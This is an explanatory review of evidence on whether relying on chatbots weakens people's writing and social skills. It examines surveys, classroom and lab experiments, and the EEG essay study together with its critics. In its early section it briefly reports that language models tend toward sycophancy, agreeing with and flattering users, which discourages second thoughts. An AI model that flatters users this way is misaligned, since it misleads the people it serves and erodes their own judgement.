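# Overreliance on language models and the erosion of writing and social skills: evidence and arguments

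## What is being claimed, and what would show it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and write text in ordinary language within seconds. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce more of it. People use them to draft emails and essays, to look things up and, less often, for personal advice or company. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT alone, and writing is one of its top three uses.

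Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, teachers, researchers and many users have worried that people who rely heavily on chatbots will get worse at writing and at dealing with other people. The worry is about users' own abilities, so it could be right even if every answer the chatbot gave were excellent.

### The claim as a chain of steps

The claim is easier to test once one takes it apart:

1. A chatbot's output arrives at once and reads convincingly.
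2. So people hand over more of their writing, and take to the chatbot matters they would otherwise have taken to another person.
3. So they practise writing less and deal with fewer people.
4. So their writing and their social skills weaken.

Any of these steps could hold while the next one fails. People might give chatbots only the writing that never taught them anything, such as routine notices. They might write less and keep the ability, as someone who rarely swims can still swim. Writing less also need not mean socializing less, since a person who lets a chatbot draft the weekly report may spend the hour saved with friends.

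Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the claim in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Someone who gets slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators has lost one narrow skill, and calculators are almost never wrong. Language models, they argue, could cause "broad deskilling" across reasoning, writing, judgement and emotional processing at once, and the models of 2025 were not reliable enough to make up for the loss. They argue that users over-rely on the output because it is fluent and sounds confident even when it is false, and that models' tendency to agree with and flatter users, known as sycophancy, discourages second thoughts. The paper is an argument, and they concede a "general lack of empirical evidence" of harm, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures. That is fair, but missing measurements leave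 the size of the harm unknown without making harm any more likely.

*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for data visualization, makes both the writing and the social-skill claims. It argues that people who delegate writing get less practice at organizing thoughts and evaluating sources, and that people who turn to AI instead of their peers get less practice at negotiating, taking another's perspective and disagreeing constructively. The paper states the hypothesis clearly but supports it weakly, because it draws largely on what its authors have seen as researchers and teachers.

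Survey and usage data provide some evidence on the early steps. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), 45% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates said that saving time makes them more likely to use AI for their studies, and 38% said that instant support does. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the count of tasks is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and a person who sends more messages may also be writing more.

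### Reliance, skill loss and missed learning

Ruth, a hypothetical writer at a housing charity, writes several funding applications a month. She relies on ChatGPT when she pastes a paragraph from it into an application, or accepts its answer about which of two openings is better. **Reliance** means using a chatbot's output in place of, or as part of, one's own work or judgement, and it is not necessarily a problem.

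**Overreliance** is reliance beyond what serves the user, either because the output is wrong or because the user loses a skill worth having. Ruth overrelies if she sends a funder a made-up statistic from a chatbot. She also overrelies if her statistics are correct but she loses the ability to make a written case and still needs it. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for single failures of judgement, and call the long-run pattern of letting a model do what one could do oneself "overdependence". They also stress that overreliance is something people do, as distinct from the trust they feel. Ruth may distrust the chatbot and still paste in its paragraph to meet a deadline.

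**Cognitive offloading** means using a tool to reduce mental effort, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorizing it. With a chatbot, it can take the form of **outsourcing**, in which the chatbot produces the answer or the text. In **assisted learning**, the user writes the text and asks the chatbot for explanations, examples or hints. Marai and colleagues draw a similar line. They count generating a first draft without planning among the uses that damage skill, and exploring a concept after trying to solve the problem among the harmless ones.

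Suppose Ruth wrote good applications for ten years, had a chatbot write them for the next two, and now cannot write one alone. This is **skill loss**, or deskilling, which *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines as the atrophy of a skill the learner once had, through sustained disuse. If she had instead used the chatbot from the start of the job and never learned to write an application, that would be **missed learning**, which the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) calls "never-skilling".

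Losing a skill and never learning it call for different evidence. *AI as Teammate* points out that skill loss is visible in principle, because scores drop on assessments that the person used to pass. If Ruth never learned the skill, she has no earlier score to compare with, and her employer could detect the gap only by comparing her with people who learned the job without a chatbot.

A habit can also change without any loss of skill. Ruth might stop planning her drafts, or pick up the chatbot's turns of phrase, and still be able to write as she used to if she had to.

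**Social skill** is the ability to start, sustain and repair dealings with others. It is distinct from how much contact a person has and how lonely they feel. A **companion chatbot** is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. If Ruth quarrels with her sister and talks it through with a companion chatbot instead of ringing a friend, that is **displacement**, meaning that time with a chatbot has replaced time with a person. Counting her phone calls or measuring her loneliness would not show whether she has also become worse at patching up quarrels.

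### An unaided test, a comparison group and a delay

Suppose Ruth's applications improve from the month she starts using ChatGPT. Her employer can't infer anything about her skill from the improvement, because the finished text mixes her contribution with the model's. The same good application could come from a writer who is learning fast or from one who only pastes. *When AI performs, what remains?* states that "assisted performance is not retained competence". The obvious remedy is an **unaided test**, which measures performance without the chatbot. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experimental study of ways to limit offloading, uses one for this reason.

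*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles, first without AI, then with the option of asking it for help, then without it again. Participants' performance while AI was available systematically overestimated how well they did alone afterwards. In the final phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

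That gap could reflect who chose to use AI rather than damage done by it, because the participants decided for themselves whether to ask, and people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask. To separate the two explanations, a study needs a comparison group, preferably with participants assigned at random.

Testing the same people before and after AI is introduced still requires a comparison group that never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposed protocol for such evaluations, discusses a study of colonoscopy at several centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The fall is a reason for concern about skill loss, but without a group of doctors who never had AI over the same months, we can't tell how much of it came from AI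 and how much from other changes.

The delay matters because a test given minutes after the chatbot is removed can mislead in either direction. Ruth may do well by using what she picked up from the chatbot's examples, but forget it by the next day. Or she may do badly because suddenly losing the help has annoyed her, or because she has not yet readjusted to working alone; *When AI performs, what remains?* names motivation and adaptation as rival explanations of such drops. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* therefore does not treat poor scores just after brief use as proof of lasting skill loss, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring some outcomes days or weeks later.

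A convincing study of Ruth's case could start with several hundred experienced writers each writing an application alone. A lottery would then decide who gets a chatbot for the next year. After that, everyone would work without one for a few weeks and write another application alone. Graders who do not know who had the chatbot would mark both applications. A study of missed learning would use the same design with beginners. For social skill, the final task would have to involve another person, such as resolving a disagreement, rather than a questionnaire about one's own friendships.

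### How to read the size of an effect

Researchers measure skill on different scales, so they often express results in **standard deviations (SD)**. The SD measures how spread out the scores in a group are. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. **Cohen's d** is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD.

A randomized study of 52 software developers, which *When AI performs, what remains?* reports, makes a convenient example. The developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without, and then took a quiz. The average score was about 50% for those who had used AI and 67% for the others, and d was 0.74. The SD must then have been about 23 points:

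d = (67 − 50) / 23 ≈ 0.74

If the SD had been 40 points, the same 17-point gap would have given a d of 0.43, because the two groups would have overlapped more. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.74 means that the average person in the better group outscored about 77% of the other group. The figure is 69% for a d of 0.5, 58% for 0.2, and 50% for zero. Estimates of d from small samples are imprecise. With 52 people in two equal groups, a measured d of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 1.3.

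### How many people use chatbots this way, and what they fear

In surveys, many more people report using chatbots for writing than for company. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) breaks this use down by purpose. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) reports an earlier US poll. For *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) worked with Gallup to survey 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers only social and personal uses.

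| Survey | Writing | Company or emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, US adults, July 2025 | 34% have used AI to write emails | 16% for companionship |
| Lira and colleagues, Americans aged 18–28, October 2025 | 45% in the past month | 17% for companionship |
| Stephenson and Armstrong, UK undergraduates, December 2025 | 56% generate text; 12% have put AI text directly into assessed work | 15% for friendship, company, advice or loneliness |
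| Pew Research Center, US adults, February 2026 | No separate figure; 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work tasks | 10% for emotional support or advice; 4% for companionship |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, US adult internet users, May 2026 | No figure | 27% for any of seven personal purposes |

Estimates of how many people use AI for company range from 4% to 27%, and much of that range comes from how the questions are worded. The 27% covers adult internet users who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes. Two-thirds of that group had used it to amuse themselves, while only a fifth had turned to it when lonely. That fifth is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. Lira and colleagues even report two figures from a single survey, 17% for companionship in their main text and 23% for "friend/companionship" in their supplement.

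Fear of the effect is more common than either use. In the Gallup survey, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes people less smart and 62% that it makes people learn less. These answers are young Americans' beliefs about people in general. They aren't evidence that the effect exists, because the survey didn't test anyone's skill and respondents can't see how well other people would write without help. People are less gloomy about themselves, though the questions differ too much for a strict comparison. In Pew Research Center's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 thought that chatbots hurt their own creativity and 25% thought that chatbots help it, while a third did not use chatbots.

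Lira and colleagues also described one of their writing experiments to 150 people and asked which participants would learn most. Nearly two-thirds ranked practising alone above practising with AI, but the participants who practised with AI learned more.

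## Why would fast, convincing answers lead people to practise less?

Researchers have proposed several ways a chatbot could reduce practice. It may do the work that people would otherwise have practised on. Its speed may lead people to expect tasks to take less effort, so they give up sooner when they work alone. Its answers may also be so convincing that people stop checking them. A counterargument is that a chatbot can teach people more per hour of effort, so they practise less and learn just as much.

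### Offloading removes the practice

Suppose Ruth has to explain to a funder why her charity's night shelter needs a second caseworker. If she writes the paragraph herself, she has to recall what the current caseworker does, choose the facts that matter to this funder, put them in order and check that each point follows from the last. If she pastes her notes into ChatGPT, she gets a paragraph without doing any of this.

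Recalling something strengthens the memory of it more than rereading does. A student who closes the textbook and writes down what she remembers will usually know more a week later than one who spends the same time rereading, although rereading feels more productive. Psychologists call this kind of recall **practice testing**. It rehearses what the student will have to do later, and failed attempts show her what she doesn't know. Composing a paragraph also exercises recall, along with selecting and ordering. **Desirable difficulties** is the wider term for conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but improve later performance. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), a paper on when AI helpers should step in, cites work showing that effortful learning can improve both long-term retention and transfer to new problems. Difficulty isn't valuable in itself, so tutors face what education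 researchers call the "assistance dilemma" of giving enough help to keep the learner from getting stuck without removing the exercise.

*Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes a review in which the psychologists Cash, Kelly, Macnamara and Risko apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that skipping practice almost certainly harms the development of skills, such as algebra or flying a plane, and that existing skills decay without practice. But they doubt that offloading will do much to shrink basic abilities, such as attention and working memory, because training hardly changes them. On this view, Ruth could become worse at funding applications without losing her capacity to think.

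Dolan also describes experiments by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic from either a chatbot's summary or a web search. Those who read the summary put in less effort, even when both groups got the same core facts. The chatbot users also wrote shorter, less factual and less original advice on the topic afterwards.

How much effort would a sensible person withdraw? *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) contains a model of a student with an essay to write. The student values knowledge for its own sake, with weight ω_K, and the quality of the essay, with weight ω_Q. Each unit of knowledge improves the essay by φ. Learning something is therefore worth ω_K + φω_Q. If AI writes the essay, the student's knowledge no longer improves it, the second term vanishes, and research effort falls by the fraction

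φω_Q / (ω_K + φω_Q)

For example, with equal weights and φ = 0.5, the fall is one third. A student who cares only about the mark has an ω_K of zero and stops doing research altogether. Writing effort falls by a larger fraction than research effort, because writing also contributed directly to the essay. If the same student uses AI as a tutor, research effort rises because each hour of research teaches more. So in this model the loss of practice depends on what the person wants from the task, and on deadline day Ruth mostly wants a finished application.

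### Answers and hints in Turkish maths classes

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school to test what happens when students can get answers from a chatbot while practising. They reported the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which *PNAS* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

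The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their textbook and notes, with GPT Base, or with GPT Tutor. GPT Base was a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Tutor used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution.

During practice, the GPT Base classes scored 48% higher than the textbook classes, and the GPT Tutor classes 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base classes scored 17% lower than the textbook classes, while the GPT Tutor classes did about the same. The textbook classes averaged only 0.32 out of 1, so the 17% reduction from GPT Base was 0.054 points, or about 0.2 SD.

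Bastani and colleagues think the GPT Base students copied its answers, and they have good evidence. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had absorbed the faulty reasoning, those exam scores should have fallen too. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors, although anyone reading the working could have caught many of them. The students' most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

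The trial is weaker evidence that hints protected the GPT Tutor classes. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, so it was more accurate as well as less likely to give away answers. It did not improve exam results, even though students using it did better in practice. Students with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam, and those with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less.

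### Instant answers and the willingness to keep trying

The GPT Base students may have done worse simply because they had practised less. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) propose a further effect in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They argue that when a chatbot finishes every problem in seconds, people start to expect problems to take seconds, and working alone feels harder than it used to. People then turn to the chatbot again, which shifts the expectation further. The researchers add that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of.

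Liu and colleagues ran three experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 people in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to work with GPT-5 in a sidebar or without AI. In the two experiments on fractions, GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of low persistence.

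| Experiment | People analysed | Share solved alone (after AI / no AI) | Share skipped (after AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 (not significant) |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in Experiment 1. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed people who couldn't do fractions from the group without AI, but those in the AI group could copy the answers and stay in. The exclusions, which also covered failed attention checks, removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the AI group. If the AI group had also lost 26%, it would have had about 44 fewer people. If none of those 44 solved any test problems, the remaining 141 averaged about 0.75, no worse than the group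 without AI. This is the worst case, but it means Experiment 1 can't establish the effect on its own.

In Experiment 2, the researchers excluded people based on three easy problems that everyone did before the AI appeared, which removed similar shares of the two groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, or 0.20 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). The gap remained among people who had solved all three easy problems. Skips counted as wrong answers, so skipping could account for up to half of the gap.

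Experiment 3 used short texts with multiple-choice questions, like those in the American SAT. Both differences were significant, at 0.42 SD each. But the AI group's skip rate of 0.08 means about one skipped problem for every four people, so at least three-quarters of the group didn't skip anything. The experiments give fair evidence that people do somewhat worse just after losing the chatbot, and more mixed evidence that they give up more.

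After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly taken answers later solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences don't prove that taking answers caused the worse results, though Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had similar pretest scores.

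The results for the remaining 12%, who had the AI but said they had not used it, weaken that reassurance. They solved 89% of the test problems, while the group without AI solved 77%, although both had worked alone and their pretest scores were nearly equal. The 12-point gap probably reflects something about people who turn down the AI's answers that the pretest did not detect. It is as large as the gap between the people who took answers from the AI and the group without AI.

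The idea that fast answers change how long people expect a problem to take remains untested. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems, but they did not ask participants how long a problem ought to take or compare a fast chatbot with a slow one. An experiment could make that comparison by having half the participants wait a minute for each reply. The nearest evidence comes from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, which varied the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles. Once the AI was gone, participants in the low-cost group took 112 seconds on average to respond, compared with 87 seconds in the high-cost group and 92 in the group that had no AI. Accuracy did not differ. Low-cost help may therefore leave people slower, but lost practice would explain this just as well as changed expectations would. Participants had a lot to gain from practice, since those who never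 asked for help nearly doubled their rate of correct answers within the study.

### Convincing answers and the habit of checking

People can still exercise judgement when they use a chatbot by checking its answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it **cognitive surrender** when someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from ordinary offloading, in which the person stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator to add up a budget. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), surrender begins when the output "supersedes rather than supports the user's judgment".

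Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. It gave a short explanation with each answer.

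In the first study, people without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had one consulted it only about half the time, and they solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how much people surrendered. Many people reach the chatbot's wrong answer unaided, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 46% to 31% is better evidence, because it shows that people gave wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided.

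In a later study, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. So people can check more when they have a reason to, though even then they accepted most of the errors. In another study, a 30-second time limit did not reliably change how often participants followed bad advice. Shaw and Nave did not test anyone's skill afterwards. The chatbot also always sounded confident, so the experiments can't show how much its tone influenced whether people followed its advice.

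In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab tested people's unaided judgement after they had used a chatbot. They followed 67 adults through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged new items alone.

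When people started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations with the chatbot, and accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average during the chats. But accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the fall came from people mistaking fake items for real ones. Over the same weeks, the share of participants' messages that expressed agreement with the chatbot rose from 21% to 28.5%.

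This is thin evidence of skill loss. Both scores behind the 15-point decline come from tests taken straight after a chat, although Conner-Simons, in MIT's news story *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes the decline as a comparison with performance "before the study started". The fairer measure of lasting skill is accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared. That fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so it may not have changed at all. Rani and colleagues mention tiredness as a possible reason for the sharper drop after the chats. They also had no group that judged news for a month without AI, and such a group might have become bored and careless too. The study does show that three sessions of being persuaded of the right answers did not make people noticeably better at finding them.

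MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* concludes that chatbots should ask questions instead of giving answers. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to spot more fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). But this result only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047), and the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, so chance alone could easily have produced a result like it.

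### Less effort, but more learning per hour

All these mechanisms treat lost effort as lost learning. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, an earlier version of *Coach not crutch*, disagree. A chatbot can also supply a good example, fitted to the person's own task, at the moment when it is useful. Their framework splits learning into two factors:

skill gained = effort × learning per unit of effort

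Suppose a new colleague of Ruth's practises funding applications for 10 hours and gains 10 points on some scale of skill, or one point an hour. With a chatbot she practises for only 7 hours, a fall of 30%. To gain the same 10 points, she has to learn 10 / 7 ≈ 1.43 points an hour, which is 43% faster. If her practice time halves, she has to learn twice as fast, and if it falls by 90%, ten times as fast. If she only pastes the chatbot's answers, she gets no practice, so no rate of learning can make up the loss.

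A 43% rise in the rate of learning is plausible for a beginner, who may spend hours polishing an application without knowing what a good one looks like. In Lira and colleagues' writing experiments, the people who practised with AI learned more. But success during practice is a poor sign that the rate has risen. The GPT Tutor classes more than doubled their practice scores and gained nothing on the exam.

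The formula also gives an hour spent choosing an argument the same weight as an hour spent fixing commas, though a chatbot may take over the more instructive of the two. It covers how people gain a skill but not how they keep it. After ten years of writing applications, Ruth has little to learn from another example and may mainly need to keep writing to maintain her skill.

Much of this work assumes a link between effort and skill. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, explicitly assumes that skill grows in proportion to effort, citing research on deliberate practice and desirable difficulties. It also considers the alternative that skill grows with output, as in older economic models of learning by doing, in which case a student who got more done with AI would learn more. The Turkish trial counts against this alternative, since the GPT Base classes got more done during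 practice but then did worse on the exam.

### From a single session to everyday life

Randomised experiments have tested one part of this argument fairly well. When people are given easy answers during practice and then lose them, on average they do slightly worse minutes later. But participants in these experiments weren't free to practise less in the ordinary sense, by writing fewer letters or reading fewer articles over a year. It is an assumption that having a chatbot leads people to do so, and another that many small losses add up, since they might instead fade after a day of working alone. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of long-run decline in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, and they say explicitly that irreversible decline caused by AI is still a hypothesis, because existing studies mostly measure immediate performance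 and short-term retention.

These results also may not apply to writing. The main experiments used fractions, school maths, multiple-choice reading, puzzles and news items, none of which closely resembles Ruth's work. Copying "11/20" into a box teaches nothing about fractions, but a writer who reads a chatbot's paragraph carefully could learn something about how to build one.

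## What did the brain-activity study of essay writers find?

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest "connectivity" between parts of the brain, and at first none of them could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in. The researchers warned that people who keep relying on chatbots may build up a "cognitive debt".

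MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* lists reports by CNN, *Nature* and *The New Yorker*. More than a year later, *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study* (Betts, 2026) still presented the results as "horrifying". In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" when asked whether language models make people dumber, and ask journalists to avoid words such as "brain rot" and "damage". But the worry was already present in the paper's own abstract, which warns of "a likely decrease in learning skills".

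The team released the paper in June 2025 as a preprint, before peer review. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, still cited it as a preprint in September 2026, and no journal version or direct replication seems to have appeared by that December. The most detailed criticism is *Commentary on Kosmyna*, by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), psychologists in Vienna and Dresden. They praise the dataset but argue that the conclusions go too far. Kosmyna's team does not seem to have published a reply.

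### Three essays and an optional fourth

The participants were students and staff at five universities around Boston, with an average age of 23. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Another could use any website but no chatbot, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions over four months, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on one of three topics from the SAT, the American college entrance test. The researchers then interviewed them.

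Eighteen people came to an optional fourth session, where the researchers switched their tools without warning. Nine ChatGPT users now wrote unaided, and nine people who had written unaided now used ChatGPT. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about. The search-engine group had no fourth session.

A few people in the ChatGPT group used it only for translation or grammar, but most had it write for them. Their most common request was for an essay, and by the third session they were mostly copying and pasting. Stanković and colleagues suspect that the time limit encouraged this. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), an experiment with eight people per group, most participants began writing on their own before asking the chatbot for anything. So Kosmyna and colleagues' results are mainly about people who have ChatGPT write for them, and may not apply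 to someone like Ruth if she drafts first and asks for comments later.

Stanković and colleagues' main complaint is the sample size. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between groups. By the same formula, the more customary 80% chance would take about 100 people, still nearly twice as many as took part. Small studies can detect very large differences, so the complaint matters more for results that involve smaller ones.

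### What EEG connectivity measures

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure tiny voltage changes produced by large numbers of brain cells. Kosmyna and colleagues took 500 readings a second from each of 32 electrodes. They split the signals into frequency bands: delta (up to 4 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30).

Connectivity here is a statistical relationship between two electrodes, A and B. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts B's next reading from the last few readings of both:

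B now = b₁ × (B one reading ago) + … + a₁ × (A one reading ago) + … + error

If past readings from electrode A improve the prediction of electrode B's signal, the analysis counts this as an influence from A to B and takes its size as the strength of the connection. The equation typically used about five past readings, which cover about a hundredth of a second. This method doesn't trace nerve fibres. Because the researchers fitted the equation to two electrodes at a time, a third region that drives both can also look like a connection between them.

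Psychologists associate theta activity with working memory and alpha activity with attention turned inward, for example when someone searches their memory for ideas. These associations are loose, so researchers can't tell from an EEG recording whether a writer is composing a good argument or worrying about the time.

### Weaker connectivity with ChatGPT

The researchers compared the groups on all 1,024 ordered pairs of electrodes. (This includes each electrode paired with itself.) They report these counts of significant connections for the first three sessions:

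| Band | No-tool group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 78 | 31 |
| Theta | 65 | 29 |
| Alpha | 79 | 42 |

According to Stanković and colleagues, a "significant connection" is one that was significantly stronger in one group than in the other. The table therefore means that 79 alpha connections were stronger without tools and 42 were stronger with ChatGPT, not that the ChatGPT users had only 42 working alpha connections. Even this reading is uncertain, because Kosmyna and colleagues also write that no theta connection was stronger in the ChatGPT group, which conflicts with the table's count of 29.

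At the usual 5% threshold, about 51 of the 1,024 comparisons would look significant by luck even if the groups did not differ, roughly 26 in each direction. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues object that Kosmyna's team doesn't specify which comparisons it corrected or how strictly. If the counts are uncorrected, the ChatGPT group's 29 and 31 connections are about what luck would produce, while the no-tool group's 65 to 79 are well above that. But neighbouring electrodes pick up similar signals, so false positives come in clusters, and one cluster could add dozens of connections. The difference between these two groups is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

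The claim that connectivity fell steadily with the amount of help is weaker. It implies that the search-engine group falls between the other two, but in a direct comparison of the search-engine and ChatGPT groups, total alpha connectivity was almost equal (0.90 and 0.89) and theta connectivity was higher with ChatGPT (0.92 against 0.83).

Stanković and colleagues argue that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy, shifting attention or low motivation as well as less thinking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports a similar objection from other sceptics, who add that the participants had little at stake. Kosmyna and colleagues themselves interpret weak connectivity in more than one way. When connectivity fell from session to session in the ChatGPT group, they suggested that the users' brains had become more efficient with practice, as experts' brains do.

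People who paste an essay probably still put in less effort than people who compose one, but the chat logs already show this, and the EEG adds little evidence.

### Quoting one's own essay

After each session, the interviewer asked participants to quote a sentence from their essay without looking. The number who did so correctly, out of 18, was:

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
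| 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The gap in session 1 is so large that the small sample hardly matters. Participants didn't expect the question that day, so it tested what they had remembered without trying. From session 2 on, they knew it was coming, and most ChatGPT users managed a quotation. Chance alone would produce a gap the size of the one remaining in session 3, 12 against 16, more than one time in five.

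Remembering a sentence word for word is also a poor measure of understanding. Stanković and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to memorize, and one ChatGPT user complained about long sentences. The interviewer also asked participants to summarize their arguments, which would have been a better test, but the paper does not report how well they did.

Participants who used a search engine quoted from their essays as well as those who used no tool. Stanković and colleagues take this as evidence against the researchers' theory that delegating more work to a tool brings more cognitive debt. The result still fits a narrower version of the theory, in which people fail to remember text because they did not compose it, whatever other help they had, because someone who looks up facts still has to write the sentences.

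### Who felt that the essay was theirs

In session 1, 16 of the 18 people without tools said the essay was entirely their own, as did nine ChatGPT users and six search-engine users. Three ChatGPT users said none of the essay was theirs, but no search-engine users said this. By session 3, all 18 people without tools claimed full ownership, along with 17 search-engine users and 12 ChatGPT users.

The interviewer asked the ChatGPT users how much of the essay was theirs and how much was ChatGPT's. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret their answers as a "diminished sense of cognitive agency". Stanković and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that these people had written less of their essays and said so. If Ruth pastes half of an application from ChatGPT and calls it half hers, her description is accurate.

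In session 1, 17 of the ChatGPT users were satisfied with their essays, compared with 15 people in the no-tool group. Kosmyna and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that the no-tool group "reported higher satisfaction". Stanković and colleagues also note this mismatch.

### The switch session

The fourth session matters most for this topic because it is the only one in which people wrote unaided after using ChatGPT. The paper's most serious contradiction is also in its account of this session. In the results section, seven of the nine people who switched from ChatGPT to no tool quoted their new essay correctly, compared with one of the nine who switched to ChatGPT. The discussion section has these figures the other way round.

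The paper's results and discussion sections conflict on how well former ChatGPT users remembered essays they had just written without it. If the results section is right, they remembered their sentences about as well as people who had never used ChatGPT in the study, and there is no sign of a lasting effect on recall. According to the discussion, they could not quote an essay they had written minutes earlier, which would be a striking lasting effect. The results section fits session 1 better, when nobody using ChatGPT could quote their essay. But a summary between the two passages mixes up the groups again, so only the original data can show which section is right.

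Another memory result is unaffected by this contradiction. All nine people who had started without tools recognized the three topics they had written about earlier, while only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. This suggests that the former ChatGPT users remembered their earlier essays less well, but it doesn't show whether they were less able to write a new one.

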